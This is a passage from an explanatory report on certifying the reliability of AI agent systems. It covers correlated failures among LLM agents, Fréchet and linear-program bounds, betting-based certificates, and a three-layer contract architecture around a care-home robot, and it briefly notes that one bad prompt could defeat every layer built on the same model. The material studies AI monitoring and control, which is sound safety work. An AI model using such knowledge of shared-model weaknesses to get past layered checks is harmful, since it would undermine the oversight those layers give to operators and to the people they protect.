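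The replacement models also differ from the original in ability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data, but their preregistered measure supports the same conclusion about sharing a model. All the main missions used mid-sized open models, and the tasks came only from retail and finance.

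In the main experiment, a mission succeeded only if both agents did, which makes it a series system, so dependence between the agents raised the success rate. Multiplying the agents' success probabilities gives 38.1%, but the actual success rate with the same model was 59.7%.

More reliable agents do not necessarily fail more independently. In a smaller experiment of 1,901 missions, the first agent used Grok 4.5 and failed only 33 times, but the second agent also failed on all 33 of those missions. That is about 17 times the joint failure rate expected under independence, compared with 2.5 times for the same-model pair in the table. The handoff may explain much of the excess. Still, the ratio can grow as failures become rarer, and the ratio is what matters for a target of 10⁻⁶.

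*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models and suggests that changing vendors offers limited protection against shared errors. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or architecture. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not find that the vendor mattered, but their agent experiment tried only one replacement of each kind, so the two results are compatible. In Kim's study, though, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. As with separately written programs, the inputs that one good model gets wrong may be hard ones that most others also get wrong.

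### What the agent data can certify

Bhardwaj and colleagues used Hailperin's linear program to turn their measurements into a certificate, adding confidence intervals to allow for sampling error. They applied it to four agents that used the same model on 717 missions. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that all four agents succeed, which they did on 53.3% of these missions.

| What the analyst measures | Range if the measurements were exact | Certified lower bound |
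|---|---|---|
| Successes of single agents and pairs (10 probabilities) | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus triples (14 probabilities) | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

Adding the triples raises the certified bound by about 17 percentage points with no new missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error. The intervals must hold for all 14 probabilities at once with 95% confidence, and the linear program then finds the worst combination within them.

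The four agents in this experiment worked on the same missions, so an analyst could also count directly how often all of them succeeded. The direct count is much simpler and gives a tighter lower limit, about 0.50 instead of 0.4116. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend it when the whole system has run from end to end. The linear program is for when the analyst has data only on smaller groups of agents.

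They also offer a certificate for teams that check results as they arrive and may stop at any time. It works like a series of bets. A team starts with a stake of 1 and bets some of it on the success of each mission, at odds that would be fair if missions succeeded with probability p₀. If the true probability never exceeds p₀, whatever happened on earlier missions, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A team whose stake reaches 20 can claim with 95% confidence that the success probability sometimes exceeds p₀. In simulations at six bet sizes, the highest rate of false certificates was 4.71%.

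Betting does not reduce the number of trials needed to rule out rare failures. For a failure target of 10⁻⁶, p₀ is 0.999999, and even the largest allowed bet multiplies the stake by only about 1.000001 after each success. The stake takes about three million successes in a row to reach 20, the same number that a fixed-length test needs.

The agents in these experiments fall far short of such a target. A certified success probability of 0.4116 allows a failure probability of up to 0.5884, almost 600,000 times 10⁻⁶. Many of these failures would be minor, such as a missing disclaimer, so the comparison reflects what the evidence can certify, not how dangerous the agents are. Even if all 18,000 missions had passed without a joint failure, they would have shown only that the probability of one was below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is still far above the target. The certificate also applies only to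 the tested models, tasks and arrangement of agents, so a model update requires repeating the certification.

### Three layers around one agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of contracts around a single agent. Its example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water. Before the robot acts, a user layer checks its plan against its instructions and the home's policies. An operational layer then uses sensor data to check that the robot is approved for the current conditions. While the robot moves, a functional layer controls speed, force and distance. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption for the next.

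Their position paper argues that no design with fewer than three layers can work, because the necessary information arrives at three different times: the plan comes first, then the robot's observations of the room, then its movements. This is a good reason to check at each stage. But the claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, since the paper counts a single component that makes all three checks in turn as a hidden three-layer design.

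The layers resemble the three barriers in our redundant system, but the paper counts the robot as safe only if all three guarantees hold. For the purpose of calculation, they form a series system. The chain rule gives

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O),

where U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. This formula is exact and does not assume independence. To use it, an analyst has to measure the operational layer on plans for which the user guarantee held, and the functional layer on runs for which both earlier guarantees held. If only the three marginal probabilities are available, the analyst can fall back on the Fréchet bound.

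Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the methods with marginal probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92:

| Method | Result | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet lower bound | 0.770 | Three marginal probabilities |
| Multiplication | 0.787 | Three marginal probabilities, and independence |
| Chain rule | 0.857 | One marginal and two conditional probabilities |

They also give a lower bound that adds the joint failure probabilities of all three pairs of layers to the Fréchet bound. With 0.02 for each pair, it gives 0.830. But their exact calculation, which also includes a probability of 0.004 that all three layers fail, gives 0.826. So 0.830 cannot be a lower bound, because adding all three pairs counts a triple failure once too often. The tree bound from an earlier section adds only two pairs and gives a valid lower bound of 0.81.

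The chain-rule result of 0.857 describes yet another system, because its conditional probability of 0.94 for the operational layer implies that the first two layers fail together with probability 0.043, not 0.02. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how easily separate estimates of dependence can contradict one another. A linear program would detect the conflict, because no joint distribution would satisfy all the constraints.

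For very small failure probabilities, the Fréchet bound is nearly as tight as multiplication, as it was for the series system of 1,000 components. The three layers would meet a target of 10⁻⁶ if each had a failure probability of at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. The hard part would be showing that a layer built around a language model fails that rarely.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably estimate the probabilities in their formulas. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the steps are not independent samples, and the uncertainty grows as more layers are combined. If the same language model serves several layers, one bad prompt may make them all fail. In their formula, if each layer's failure probability is fixed, more overlap between failures makes the whole system safer. They warn of the opposite, that a higher rate of joint failure increases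 the true risk, which would be right if one layer were supposed to catch another's failures.

Another open problem is what happens to a contract when real conditions drift from those in testing. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the change instead of lapsing. This requires a measure of how far a situation is from the tested ones. Such measures exist for quantities like time and speed, but not yet for the meaning of a plan.

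The architecture covers only one agent, and Bensalem and colleagues say a system with several would need another layer to check where messages come from. Even when agents are meant to work in isolation, their isolation is an assumption that needs a contract.

### World models and the Safeguarded AI programme

The guaranteed safe AI proposal from the first section requires much more than a contract around one agent. A world model for a power grid, for example, might have to cover the equipment, the weather, the operators and the AI system in control. Different experts would have to model these parts, so they would need a common mathematical language and a precise rule for joining their models.

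The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, set out to build such tools in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Under the original plan, researchers would develop a language and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Machine-learning teams would train AI systems to help write the models and to produce solutions with proofs that people could check. Other teams would then try the approach in areas such as energy. The programme has since shifted its emphasis from training dedicated AI systems to the tools for modelling and proof.

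Better tools could make it much easier to write models and check proofs, but a common language does not provide the missing probabilities. If a heatwave both raises demand on the grid and makes operators more likely to err, someone has to include the heatwave in the demand model and the operator model, and justify a conditional contract for each. If the grid also relies on a neural network to read its sensors, that network needs an error table or a monitor, which brings all the difficulties that TaxiNet had.

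Nobody appears to have published a composed probability bound for a world model of this breadth, at 10⁻⁶ or any other useful level. In the large examples from earlier sections, such as the agreement protocol with two billion states and the ring of 1,000 heated rooms, the components follow a few known rules and affect one another only through interfaces the modellers fixed in advance.
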